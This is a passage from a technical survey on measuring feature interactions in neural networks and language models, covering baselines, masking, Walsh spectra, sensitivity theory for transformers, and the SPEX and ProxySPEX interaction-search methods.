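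Another option is to compute exact values for only a few features. Zhou and colleagues chose five white and five black stones and left the rest on the board. The dividends therefore measure interactions among these ten stones with all the others present, and could differ on an emptier board. For text, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients to pick the most influential words and then looked for interactions among those. This can miss the features that matter most for interactions, such as the two in the exclusive-or network, which each score zero when both are on.

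## Choosing the baseline, the reference distribution and the output scale

Dividends and interaction indices both depend on what replaces a missing feature and on the scale of the output. These choices can create interactions, remove them or increase their number without any change to the network.

### One function, several answers

For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), the pair's dividend is (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the baseline values.

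| Baseline | Constant | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the output of 1, but in the last row the product looks like a main effect of x₂ because x₁ is already at its baseline.

The number of interactions can change even more. Suppose a network has ten on/off features and outputs 1 only when all of them are on. If "off" is the baseline, the all-on input has a single nonzero dividend. If we instead explain the all-off input with "on" as the baseline, which could happen in a table where "on" is the most common value, the output is 1 when every feature is at its baseline and 0 once any feature takes its actual value. Apart from a constant, this is the ten-word OR of the previous section with its signs reversed. The same AND function now has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 main effects and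 interactions, each of magnitude 1, instead of a single interaction.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that a product of terms (xⱼ − δⱼ) has one nonzero dividend if every feature's baseline value equals its δⱼ. If m baseline values differ from their δⱼ, the product can have up to 2^m nonzero dividends, counting the constant. For example, at the input (3, 4), w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) has a single nonzero dividend, w, with the baseline (2, 3). With the baseline (1, 1), it has a constant of 2w, main effects of −4w and −3w, and an interaction of 6w.

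The highest-order dividend of a product is also more sensitive to the baseline than a linear main effect is. If a different baseline makes every difference xⱼ − bⱼ 20% larger, the main effect grows by 20%, the dividend for a product of two features by 44%, and the dividend for a product of five by 149%.

### Log-odds, probabilities and similarities

Suppose two features each add 2 to a classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They don't interact on that scale. If the log-odds start at 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88 with either feature and to 0.98 with both, so the mixed difference is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.5 = −0.28. The result also depends on the starting point:

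| Log-odds with both features absent | Interaction in log-odds | In probability | In log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

Log-odds are usually better for studying what a classifier has learned, because converting them to probabilities adds interactions of its own. Ren and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class. Probabilities suit questions about the final decision, since a second piece of evidence matters less once the model is nearly certain.

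Some methods use a less direct output. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows, scores each masked input by how similar its predicted class distribution is to the full input's. This works for ranking features by importance but can mislead about interactions. If one feature adds 2 to the log-odds and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged but removing either one alone changes it, so the similarity score would show a positive interaction between two features whose effects add.

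### What to put in place of a missing feature

For images, the simplest replacements for masked pixels are black pixels (zero), average pixels and a blurred copy of the image. Each needs only one model call per mask and always gives the same result. However, black or grey patches can create new edges, and blurring keeps the coarse shapes.

Ren and colleagues measured how much interaction strength remained in randomly masked images, as a share of the strength in the originals. A lower share is better. They subtracted the strength found in white noise and used 20 images from each dataset.

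| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Sampled to fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

No simple replacement is best on both datasets. Zero is the worst on MNIST and the best of the three on CIFAR-10.

Ren and colleagues learn baseline values by optimising for sparse interactions. A poor baseline splits one high-order interaction into many low-order ones, so they adjust the baseline values to reduce the effect of adding a feature when few others are present. On synthetic functions with known baseline values and features that are either 0 or 1, this recovered about 98% of the baseline values to within 0.5.

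The known answers are based on the assumption that the sparsest explanation is the true one. One test function contains the term −1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94). When both features equal 1, the supposedly correct baseline gives x₆ a Shapley value of −0.06, while a zero baseline gives +0.87. Ren and colleagues call the positive value wrong because the coefficient of x₆ is negative. But switching on x₆ raises the output by 1.86 when x₄ is 0, so the positive value is a correct answer to a different question. Learned baselines are useful for finding a short description, but they can't provide independent evidence that a network has few interactions.

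For text, a mask token works best as the baseline if the model was trained on masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one for a diffusion language model, which trains by filling in masked positions. Autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, don't learn a representation of a missing word, and zero vectors and padding tokens are also unlike their training inputs. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, avoided mask tokens in autoregressive models because the tokens led to degenerate outputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims that replacing words with a mask token introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts in large language models, but this needs testing for any model that wasn't trained with the token.

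Zero vectors are also a problem for methods that integrate from a baseline. When *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a language model from a zero baseline, the earliest tokens got disproportionately high scores, which obscured the decisive token, "Columbia". The gradients were large near the baseline, where the inputs were unlike the training data. Integrated Hessians may suffer less from this problem. It integrates along the same straight line from baseline to input, but the weight at a fraction u of the way along is −u ln u, which falls to zero at the baseline.

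Deleting words avoids artificial tokens but can break the sentence or change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* removes whole fields because, for example, deleting the 5 from "Age: 50" would leave "Age: 0". Deletion also shifts the positions of later words. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps them in place by preventing the model from attending to the removed token.

Another option is to fill the gaps with other words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lets the missing token take any value in the vocabulary and keeps the prompt the same length. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write fluent replacements while leaving the other words unchanged. Its explanations matched human ones better than those of standard LIME, which deletes random words and fits a linear model to the outputs. However, agreement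 with people doesn't show that an explanation describes the network. Half of the replacements are also meant to preserve the original label, which could put back the information that masking was supposed to remove. For measuring interactions, a replacement procedure that doesn't use the label is safer.

### How masking can make unrelated features interact

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. This systematic shift towards one class is called missingness bias. They found that its severity correlated strongly with the fraction of the input removed.

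A bias that grows in proportion to the number of missing features adds the same amount to every main effect and creates no interactions, but one that grows faster or slower does create them. Suppose a classifier adds up the effects of ten words, but masking m of them also lowers its log-odds by 0.05m². Every pair then gets an interaction of −0.1, whichever other words are masked, and the 45 pairs add up to −4.5. Similar interactions between unrelated words are therefore a warning sign of this bias.

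Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by fitting a linear transformation of the network's outputs, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the full inputs. A single transformation for all masks only adds a constant and mixes the dividends of different classes, but they recommend a separate one for each fraction of features removed. This may cancel the spurious interactions above, but it could also create new ones because the transformation changes with the number of missing features. The correction also pulls predictions towards the original class even when the decisive features are missing, which could hide real effects.

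### The dispute over correlated features

We can take the missing values from training examples and average the outputs instead of using a fixed baseline. Janizek and colleagues average over several baselines when no single one is satisfactory. Averaging over examples can give a different result from using their mean as the baseline. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baselines (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give interactions of 0 and 4, which average to 2, while their mean, (0, 0), gives 1.

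This approach is expensive. Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 background examples, which would take 524,288 calls for the complete table of a ten-feature input.

A marginal reference draws the missing values without regard to the remaining features, while a conditional reference draws only values that are plausible given those features. The invented example below shows why researchers disagree about them. The three networks in the table have the same output on every real input, because x₁ always equals x₂ in the data. The features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the table gives the interaction at the input (1, 1).

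| Network | Marginal reference | Conditional reference |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | −2 |
| 2x₁ | 0 | −2 |
| x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)² | −4 | −2 |

The best argument for the marginal reference is that it describes the function the network computes. The conditional reference assigns an interaction of −2 to 2x₁, which doesn't use x₂. The −2 only corrects for double counting, as in the functional ANOVA example with correlated inputs. In an experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues with feature correlations of 0.9, a feature irrelevant to the target got as large a conditional effect as the relevant ones. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, concludes that the conditional approach is unsound from a causal perspective. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds a practical advantage: the marginal reference shows whether a model uses body mass index or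 weight, which helps with debugging.

The best argument for the conditional reference is that the marginal one depends on inputs that never occur. The −4 in the last row comes entirely from cases where x₁ and x₂ differ. A flexible model's output in those cases may be arbitrary, because training never constrained it. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that such outputs have little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also objects to the causal argument, which concerns what changes the model's prediction rather than the outcome in the world.

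Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional references depends on the application. They found that different references worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery. For interactions in a trained network, the marginal reference is the better default, because the conditional one mixes the network's interactions with correlations in the data. The marginal reference can still make the network extrapolate, so it is worth checking how many of the combined inputs look realistic.

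For numeric features, *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposes accumulated local effects as a compromise. The method computes mixed differences over small steps around real data points, averages them locally and adds them up across the range. It assigns no interaction to the additive function x₁ + x₂, and the network only has to extrapolate by a small step. The method can't be used for words, because there are no small steps between a word being present and absent.

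### Which masks to sample

For long inputs, we can only evaluate some of the masks. Uniform sampling makes every mask equally likely, so each feature is missing half the time. In a 100-word review, about 95% of the masks remove between 40 and 60 words. The resulting scores describe the network's behavior on heavily damaged texts unlike real reviews.

For example, suppose a review contains ten positive words, and the network outputs the number present, up to a maximum of three. Any two of these words interact only when exactly two of the other eight are present. If we sample uniformly from all subsets of the words, the average interaction is −0.11. If we instead keep each word with a probability of 0.9, the average is about −0.00002, because more than two of the other eight words are almost always present. Both averages are correct, but only the second describes the network on nearly complete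 reviews.

Keeping more words makes the estimate noisier because a mixed difference requires masks that remove both words. These make up 25% of uniform masks but only 1% when we keep 90% of the words. If each output has the same independent noise and we average each of the four cases separately, we need 7.7 times as many masks at the higher keep rate for the same precision.

### How much do rankings change?

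Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of seven language models on four English classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. The win rate is how often the selected tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size.

For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% when tokens were deleted but 42.6%, worse than chance, when they were replaced. This was the largest gap between the two removal methods. Gradient scores stayed at about 83–84%, so which explanation was better depended on how tokens were removed. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention scores, changing the removal method moved the win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 percentage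 points. For Qwen on the same task, the two removal methods gave almost identical win rates, 77.3% and 77.5%.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) found a more stable ranking in Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The models named three features of a prompt in order of importance, and the researchers tested how necessary each one was for the decision. Substituting a contrasting value gave average scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322. Blanking out the feature instead lowered the scores to 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254 but left their order unchanged.

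Both studies tested individual features or sets of tokens, not interactions. Interaction rankings may well be less stable, because each score combines several masked outputs.

### A robustness check

This check compares pairwise interactions in one text under eight settings. It assumes a classifier with accessible probabilities.

1. Choose ten words, including those in the suspected interaction and a few that should have nothing to do with each other. Leave the rest of the text in place.
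2. Compute all 1,024 masked outputs once with deletion and once with random words from other texts. Average the second set over five draws. This takes 6,144 calls in total.
3. Look at the output with all ten words missing. In the film-review model used by Fumagalli and colleagues, the baseline input scored 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1, so "no information" already counted as a positive review.
4. Repeat the masking on a sample of other texts and compare the predicted classes with those for the full texts. Sridhar and colleagues measure the difference as Σ q ln(q/p), where p and q are the shares of each class before and after masking. If the classes were evenly split before, a 60/40 split gives 0.02 and a 90/10 split gives 0.37.
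5. For each removal method, calculate all 45 pairwise interactions in log-odds and in probability, averaging over backgrounds with keep rates of 0.5 and 0.9. This requires no further calls.
6. Compare the signs and rankings across the eight settings. Repeat the random replacements with new words to see how much disagreement comes from chance alone.

If the result changes between log-odds and probability, the output scale is responsible. If it changes with the keep rate, other words in the text affect the interaction. If it changes with the removal method, at least one kind of replacement is probably adding or preserving information. Similar interactions among the unrelated words suggest missingness bias. If a pair's interaction keeps its sign and approximate rank in all eight settings, a single number is enough. For other pairs, it is better to report the range and the settings that produced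 each end.

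## Measuring interaction order with Walsh spectra

Functional ANOVA can also measure how much each interaction matters for a single input, if we apply it to the network's outputs on masked versions of that input, with every mask equally likely. Each term is then a parity function multiplied by a number called the Walsh coefficient.

### From masked outputs to shares of variance

For n features and a group T, the Walsh coefficient is

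F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), over all sets S of kept features.

The sign is positive if the mask keeps an even number of the features in T and negative if it keeps an odd number. In the three-word example, the masks that keep both "not" and "bad" or neither of them have an average output of 1.25, and those that keep exactly one have an average output of −2. F(12) is half the difference between these averages, which is 1.625.

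Parity functions for different groups are uncorrelated over the masks and each has variance 1, so the output's variance is the sum of F(T)² over all nonempty groups, which is 3.98 here.

| Group | F(T) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1.125 | 31.8% |
| bad | −0.125 | 0.4% |
| film | −0.125 | 0.4% |
| not, bad | 1.625 | 66.3% |
| not, film | 0.125 | 0.4% |
| bad, film | 0.125 | 0.4% |
| not, bad, film | −0.125 | 0.4% |

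Order one accounts for 32.5% of the variance, order two for 67.1% and order three for 0.4%, so the mean dimension is 1.68. The main effect of "bad" is tiny because the word lowers the output by 3 when "not" is absent and raises it by 3 or 4 when "not" is present. These effects nearly cancel on average, so the variance appears in the interaction between the two words instead.

Walsh coefficients and dividends contain the same information. Let χ be −1 for a kept feature and 1 for a masked one. An AND of the features in S is then the product of (1 − χ)/2 over those features. Multiplying this out gives 2^|S| parity functions, each with a weight of plus or minus 1/2^|S|. Adding up the contributions of all dividends gives

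F(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ I(S)/2^|S|, over all sets S that contain T.

For "not", this is −(−1/2 + 6/4 + 1/8) = −1.125. In the other direction, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), again over all sets T that contain S. They also show that the Banzhaf interaction index of a group is (−2)^|S| F(S), which gives 4 × 1.625 = 6.5 for "not" and "bad". (The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* by Butler and colleagues prints −2F(T) for groups of every size, but this is correct only for single features.)

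The full spectrum requires all 2ⁿ masked outputs, but we can estimate the mean dimension from fewer by using the total indices, as with continuous inputs. For random masks, a feature's total index, before division by the variance, is a quarter of the mean squared change in output when we switch that feature on or off.

### The same function in two bases

Whether a function has few or many interactions depends on which of the two descriptions we use. The table compares four functions of ten features, and its counts include the constant term where it isn't zero.

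| Function | Nonzero dividends | Nonzero Walsh coefficients | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features present | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| AND (1 if all are present) | 1 | 1,024 | 5.005 |
| OR (1 if any is present) | 1,023 | 1,024 | 5.005 |
| Parity (1 if an even number are present, otherwise −1) | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |

For parity, the dividend of a group S has magnitude 2^|S|, so the largest is 1,024 even though the output stays between −1 and 1. The AND, by contrast, has only one dividend, of order ten, but order-ten Walsh terms account for just 0.1% of its variance. An interaction's order in one basis is therefore a poor guide to its order in the other.

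The three-feature vote from the discussion of Shapley indices is a smaller example of this. Its dividends are 1 for each pair and −2 for all three features. In the Walsh basis, it has no pairwise interactions, and its variance is 75% at order one and 25% at order three.

One advantage of the Walsh basis is that it treats presence and absence symmetrically. Swapping a feature's actual value with its baseline only flips the sign of the coefficients that include it. The ten-feature AND that turned into 1,023 effects when its baseline changed therefore has the same shares of variance under either baseline. Other changes of baseline can still affect these shares, as can the choice of masks.

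Kang and colleagues prefer Walsh coefficients because dividends amplify noise. If each masked output has independent noise with variance s², the noise in every Walsh coefficient has variance s²/2ⁿ, whatever its order, so noise in the high orders no longer dominates the list. A ten-way interaction is still no easier to detect. With ten features, the coefficient for the whole group is its dividend divided by 1,024, and the standard deviation of the noise shrinks by the same factor.

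Noise affects the shares of variance because it is spread evenly over all groups of features, and most groups are medium-sized. With ten features, 66% of the noise variance falls in orders four to six. A peak at orders near half the number of features is therefore a warning sign of noise. An AND or OR of all the features produces the same peak, but the AND also produces one dividend far above the noise, and the OR does too once we swap the presence and absence of features.

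### Variance by order in two language models

Kang and colleagues' results contain a good estimate of variance by order, although they didn't set out to measure it. They fitted Faith-Banzhaf formulas of increasing maximum order and tested how well these predicted the outputs for 10,000 random masks per input. When all masks are equally likely, the best formula of a given maximum order keeps exactly the Walsh coefficients up to that order, so its R² is the share of variance at those orders, apart from fitting error.

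| Input | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 75% | 93% | 98% | – |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | – | – |
| Questions on articles, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| Questions on articles, 16–31 sentences | 49% | 66% | 72% | – |
| Questions on articles, 32–63 sentences | 45% | 59% | – | – |

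DistilBERT classified the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. For the shortest inputs, these shares of variance imply a mean dimension of about 1.2 for the reviews and at least 2.4 for the questions. So "low order" is a fair description of the sentiment model on short reviews, but in the question-answering task, 16% of the variance lies above order four.

The two results differ in task, features and output as well as model. The questions require facts from several sentences, which is close to an AND, and their features are sentences rather than words. The output is a class logit for the reviews and the log-perplexity of the original answer for the questions. Fitting error probably makes the shares too low for the longer inputs.

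### Wide networks and low degree

Most theory about low orders covers networks whose inputs are strings of bits, with the Walsh spectrum describing the network over all possible strings. The degree of a function is the size of the largest group of bits with a nonzero coefficient. A preference for low-degree functions of bits may not carry over to masked text, since masked text can be unlike anything in the training data.

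Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, studied fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width. In this limit, a kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats two inputs, describes both untrained random networks and what they learn. On bit strings, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the parity functions. Each eigenvalue is the variance that a random network assigns to one parity function, and it depends only on that function's degree.

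The eigenvalues provably can't increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. This only weakly favors low degrees. There are far more parity functions of degree three than of degree one, so degree three can still have more variance in total.

The strength of the preference for low-degree functions depends on the network's activation function. Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random ReLU networks on seven bits and converted their outputs to yes or no. A single function appeared more than 10% of the time, and in theory the constant term accounts for over 80% of the variance. With erf, a smooth S-shaped activation, and large enough weights, no function appeared twice. In a 32-layer erf network, all odd degrees had equal eigenvalues and the even degrees had eigenvalues of zero, which puts 55% of the variance at degree three. ReLU networks therefore tend to have a low-degree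 preference, but not all neural networks do.

When Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks on polynomials of 128 bits, the best depth increased with the polynomial's degree, and going deeper made the results worse. Networks generally learned a polynomial better if the kernel gave its degree a larger share of the variance, but the relationship was loose.

### Sensitivity and transformers

For transformers, the theory uses average sensitivity, the expected number of bits in a random input that would each change the output if flipped alone. When the output is always −1 or 1, this equals Σ |T| F(T)², which is the mean dimension times the variance. It is 101 for the parity of 101 bits but about 8 for their majority, because flipping one bit changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied.

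Some formal models of transformers can't represent parity, but more realistic ones can, so transformers' difficulty learning it must have another explanation. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, propose one based on the loss landscape, which describes how the error changes with the weights. They prove that a transformer fitting a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights cause large errors. In their experiments, the landscape became steeper for parity as inputs got longer, but didn't change significantly for majority.

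This applies when the model computes the answer in one pass. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that the minima are much less steep when the model writes out intermediate steps. In a running parity, for example, this is because each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input. Beyond yes/no functions, Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity went together with better robustness and flatter minima, according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025).

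In the most recent test, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (October 2026) compared seven theories with the performance of small transformers trained from scratch and five pretrained language models. The small models had four layers and took inputs of up to 256 bits. They learned majority but failed on parity, where they couldn't fit even the training data. This suggests a problem with optimisation, as Hahn and Rofin's theory would predict. The pretrained models also failed on parity with reasoning switched off.

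Altabaa and colleagues count a task as hard under this theory if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. The resulting predictions matched:

- 6 of 9 outcomes for small models tested on the input sizes they had trained on
- 5 of 6 for small models tested on longer inputs
- 2 of 7 for the pretrained models

In every mismatch, the models failed a task that the theory didn't class as hard, such as adding binary numbers. The theory classed only parity as hard, so its correct predictions of failure all come from one function. Failure in a single pass seems likely when sensitivity is high, but low sensitivity is a poor reason to expect success.

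The small transformers could also learn the parity of a few fixed positions in a long input. This parity has low sensitivity because most bits don't affect it, even though all its variance is in a single interaction. So these results don't rule out strong interactions among a few features.

### Learning high orders one step at a time

A network can learn a high-order interaction more easily if the target also contains lower-order ones that lead up to it. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues named this the staircase property in 2021. An example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is −1 or 1. If the target is only x₁x₂x₃ and the bits are random, the target is uncorrelated with each individual bit and each product of two bits, so there is little signal early in training about which bits matter. In the staircase, x₁ is useful immediately, x₂ becomes useful once the network has found x₁, and x₃ becomes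 useful after that.

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues proposed a more general condition, the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its groups with nonzero coefficients can be ordered so that each adds at most one feature not in earlier groups. They proved that the property is necessary and nearly sufficient for very wide two-layer networks to learn functions of a few bits by stochastic gradient descent. In real data, the lower-order terms are often already present, because the product of bits that aren't balanced between −1 and 1 also has main effects, as does the product of inputs with a nonzero mean in the section on functional ANOVA.

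Trained language models seem to have staircases in their masked outputs, meaning that when a group of features has a large Walsh coefficient, the smaller groups formed by removing one feature usually do too. Butler and colleagues listed the largest coefficients for 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one feature at a time from each listed group, the smaller group was also on the list more than 80% of the time on average.

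However, this doesn't show that the networks learned the smaller interactions first, or that they have these interactions as measured by dividends. A single AND of five features has equally large Walsh coefficients for all 32 subsets, so it would score 100% on this test despite having no lower-order dividends. Repeating the test with dividends would distinguish networks that have lower-order dividends from those that don't.

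A preference for low degrees can also lead a network to the wrong function. In *Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues left part of the input space out of training. If x₁ is always 1 in the training data, x₂ and x₁x₂ fit equally well. They found that training tends to select the low-degree solution, both in theory for simpler models and in experiments with transformers. If the true function is x₁x₂, a network that has learned x₂ fails whenever x₁ is −1, and a detector that finds no interaction in the network is correct.

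Ali Gorji, Andisheh Amrollahi and Andreas Krause treat the preference for low-degree terms as a fault in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer* (2023). During training, they penalise the absolute sizes of the network's Walsh coefficients, which favours functions with few large coefficients, whatever their degree. There are too many coefficients to compute individually, so they sort them into groups and penalise the size of each group's sum. They report that this helped networks learn high-degree terms, reduced spurious low-degree ones and improved generalisation on four real datasets. The penalty replaces the preference for low degree with one for sparsity, so it should help most when the target's Walsh spectrum is sparse.

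### The "representation bottleneck" and its different meaning of order

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) defines "order" as the number m of other features present when it measures the mixed difference of a pair, averaged over all backgrounds of that size, rather than as the number of features in the interaction. It reports that networks have strong interactions of low and high order but weak ones in between. This seems to contradict the low-order picture, but it concerns a different quantity.

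In the three-word example, "not" and "bad" score 6 at m = 0 and 7 at m = 1. Averaging these scores over m gives the Shapley interaction index, 6.5. If two of twelve features interact and nothing else affects them, the pair has the same score at every m from 0 to 10. An AND of three features gives each of its pairs a score of m/10, which is highest at m = 10. The AND would therefore count as a "high-order" interaction even though it involves only three features.

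Deng and colleagues measured the average absolute score in image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, with images divided into 16 by 16 patches. They also tested networks on two tabular datasets with 12 and 10 features. The scores were usually high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the features were present, and low when about half were present. The pattern appeared throughout training.

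This could result from their averaging. They take the mean over backgrounds before the absolute value, so positive and negative mixed differences cancel, and there are many more backgrounds to average over at middling sizes. A table of purely random outputs with 12 features would also show a bottleneck, because the typical score at m = 5 averages over 252 backgrounds instead of one and would be 16 times smaller than at m = 0 or m = 10.

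Deng and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the same cancellation. They assume that the gradients of the mixed differences average to zero and conclude that training affects the scores for medium-sized backgrounds less. This explains why the averages stay small, but it doesn't show whether pairs interact less on each individual background. Averaging the squares of the mixed differences would test that.

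Training networks to have stronger interactions on mid-sized backgrounds changed their accuracy by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points across six combinations of model and dataset, so the supposed bottleneck doesn't seem to hurt accuracy much. Strengthening interactions on nearly complete inputs had a clearer effect, making networks less robust to adversarial attack. In two networks trained on census data, accuracy under attack fell from 38% to 7% and from 39% to 2%. On the other tabular dataset, it fell by only about five percentage points.

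## Searching for interactions among hundreds of inputs

A text of 100 words contains about 79 million groups of two to five words. A regression with one column for each group and one row for each of 20,000 model calls would need a table with 1.6 trillion entries. A method that finds the important groups without listing all the candidates is useful at this size.

Sampling estimators list every group of inputs. Fabian Fumagalli and colleagues introduced one of the best known, SHAP-IQ, in 2023. It draws random masks and estimates each group's interaction index as a weighted average of the network's outputs. Every output counts towards every group, with a sign that depends on how many of the group's members the mask keeps. Butler and colleagues write that this approach doesn't scale past about 20 features, but the limit depends on group size. When Kang and colleagues fitted Faith-Banzhaf scores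 by regression, which also requires listing every group, they handled up to 63 features for pairs, 31 for triples and 15 for groups of four.

The estimates also get noisier as the number of features, n, grows. Thies and colleagues show that the variance of an estimated Shapley interaction index for a group of k ≥ 2 features can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. With the same number of masks, going from 20 to 100 features multiplies this ratio by 5 for pairs, 25 for triples and 625 for groups of five.

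### SPEX: making coefficients collide

SPEX assumes that only a few Walsh coefficients are large. It uses masks that add the coefficients in known combinations, then identifies which group of inputs is responsible for each large sum.

We can see how this works with "not", "bad" and "film". Suppose we always keep or mask "not" and "film" together. That leaves four masks, with outputs v(∅) = 0, v(13) = −1, v(2) = −3 and v(123) = 3. The Walsh coefficient of "not" and "bad", computed from these four alone, is

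(0 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1.75

The true coefficient is 1.625. The extra 0.125 is the coefficient of "bad" and "film". These masks can't separate the two coefficients because "not" and "film" always change together.

To find out which pair dominates, we switch "not" in all four masks, keeping it where we had masked it and masking it where we had kept it. The new outputs are −1, 0, 2 and −3, and with the same signs as before they give (−1 − 0 − 2 − 3)/4 = −1.5. Switching a feature reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains it, so this sum is −1.625 + 0.125. Since the sum changed sign, the dominant pair contains "not". Switching "film" instead gives +1.5, so the dominant pair doesn't contain "film". The dominant pair is therefore "not" and "bad", the only candidate that fits both results.

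With three words, this saves nothing, because the two sets of masks already cover the whole table. With 100 features, SPEX starts from 256 masks and gets 256 sums, each containing 2⁹² coefficients. If the spectrum is sparse, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.

Switching each feature separately would take 100 further sets of masks. SPEX instead switches many features at once, in patterns taken from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. A sum changes sign if its dominant group contains an odd number of the switched features. For 93–215 features, 40 patterns are enough to identify a group of up to five features.

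The decoder tolerates less noise when groups are larger. Kang and colleagues prove that it recovers a group if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can recover a pair with three wrong signs out of 40, but it's only guaranteed to recover a group of five if every sign is right. SPEX partly makes up for this by retrying with the least certain signs reversed. The guarantee doesn't cover groups of six or more, so if SPEX finds none, that is only weak evidence that the network has none.

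SPEX repeats the procedure with three independently drawn sets of masks. Once it identifies a group, it subtracts that group's coefficient from every sum that contains it, which can reveal another group that the first one obscured. It continues until it finds no more groups.

The total for 93–215 features is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 calls, or 7,872 if each set starts from 64 masks instead of 256. Butler and colleagues' figure of about 20,000 calls for 100 features and order five is between these two totals. The total grows slowly with input length, reaching 43,008 calls for 974–1,992 features.

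Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the R² of the predicted outputs on random masks. The table compares SPEX with SHAP, and with LIME and Banzhaf values, which give each feature a single score. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions are about a paragraph and require counting, adding or sorting.

| Input | SPEX | Better of LIME and Banzhaf | SHAP |
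|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |

SPEX always outperforms the additive methods, but on the longer DROP paragraphs it leads by only 0.04 and leaves half of the variance unexplained.

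Kang and colleagues also compared the top ten interactions for HotpotQA with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX matched these sentences better than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap did. This comparison tests relevance more than interaction, because a group gets the maximum score whenever annotators marked all its sentences, whether or not the model combines them. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the related criticism that the annotations are a flat set, while SPEX returns combinations.

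### ProxySPEX: letting trees do the search

ProxySPEX replaces the coded masks with random ones and the decoder with gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It has four steps:

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and record the network's output for each.
2. Fit the trees to predict the output from the mask, choosing their depth, number and learning rate by cross-validation.
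3. Compute the trees' Walsh coefficients exactly and keep the largest.
4. Refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

Step 3 works from the leaves upwards. A leaf has only a constant. At a split on a feature, each coefficient is the average of its values in the two branches, and half the difference between those values becomes the coefficient of the same group of features plus the splitting feature.

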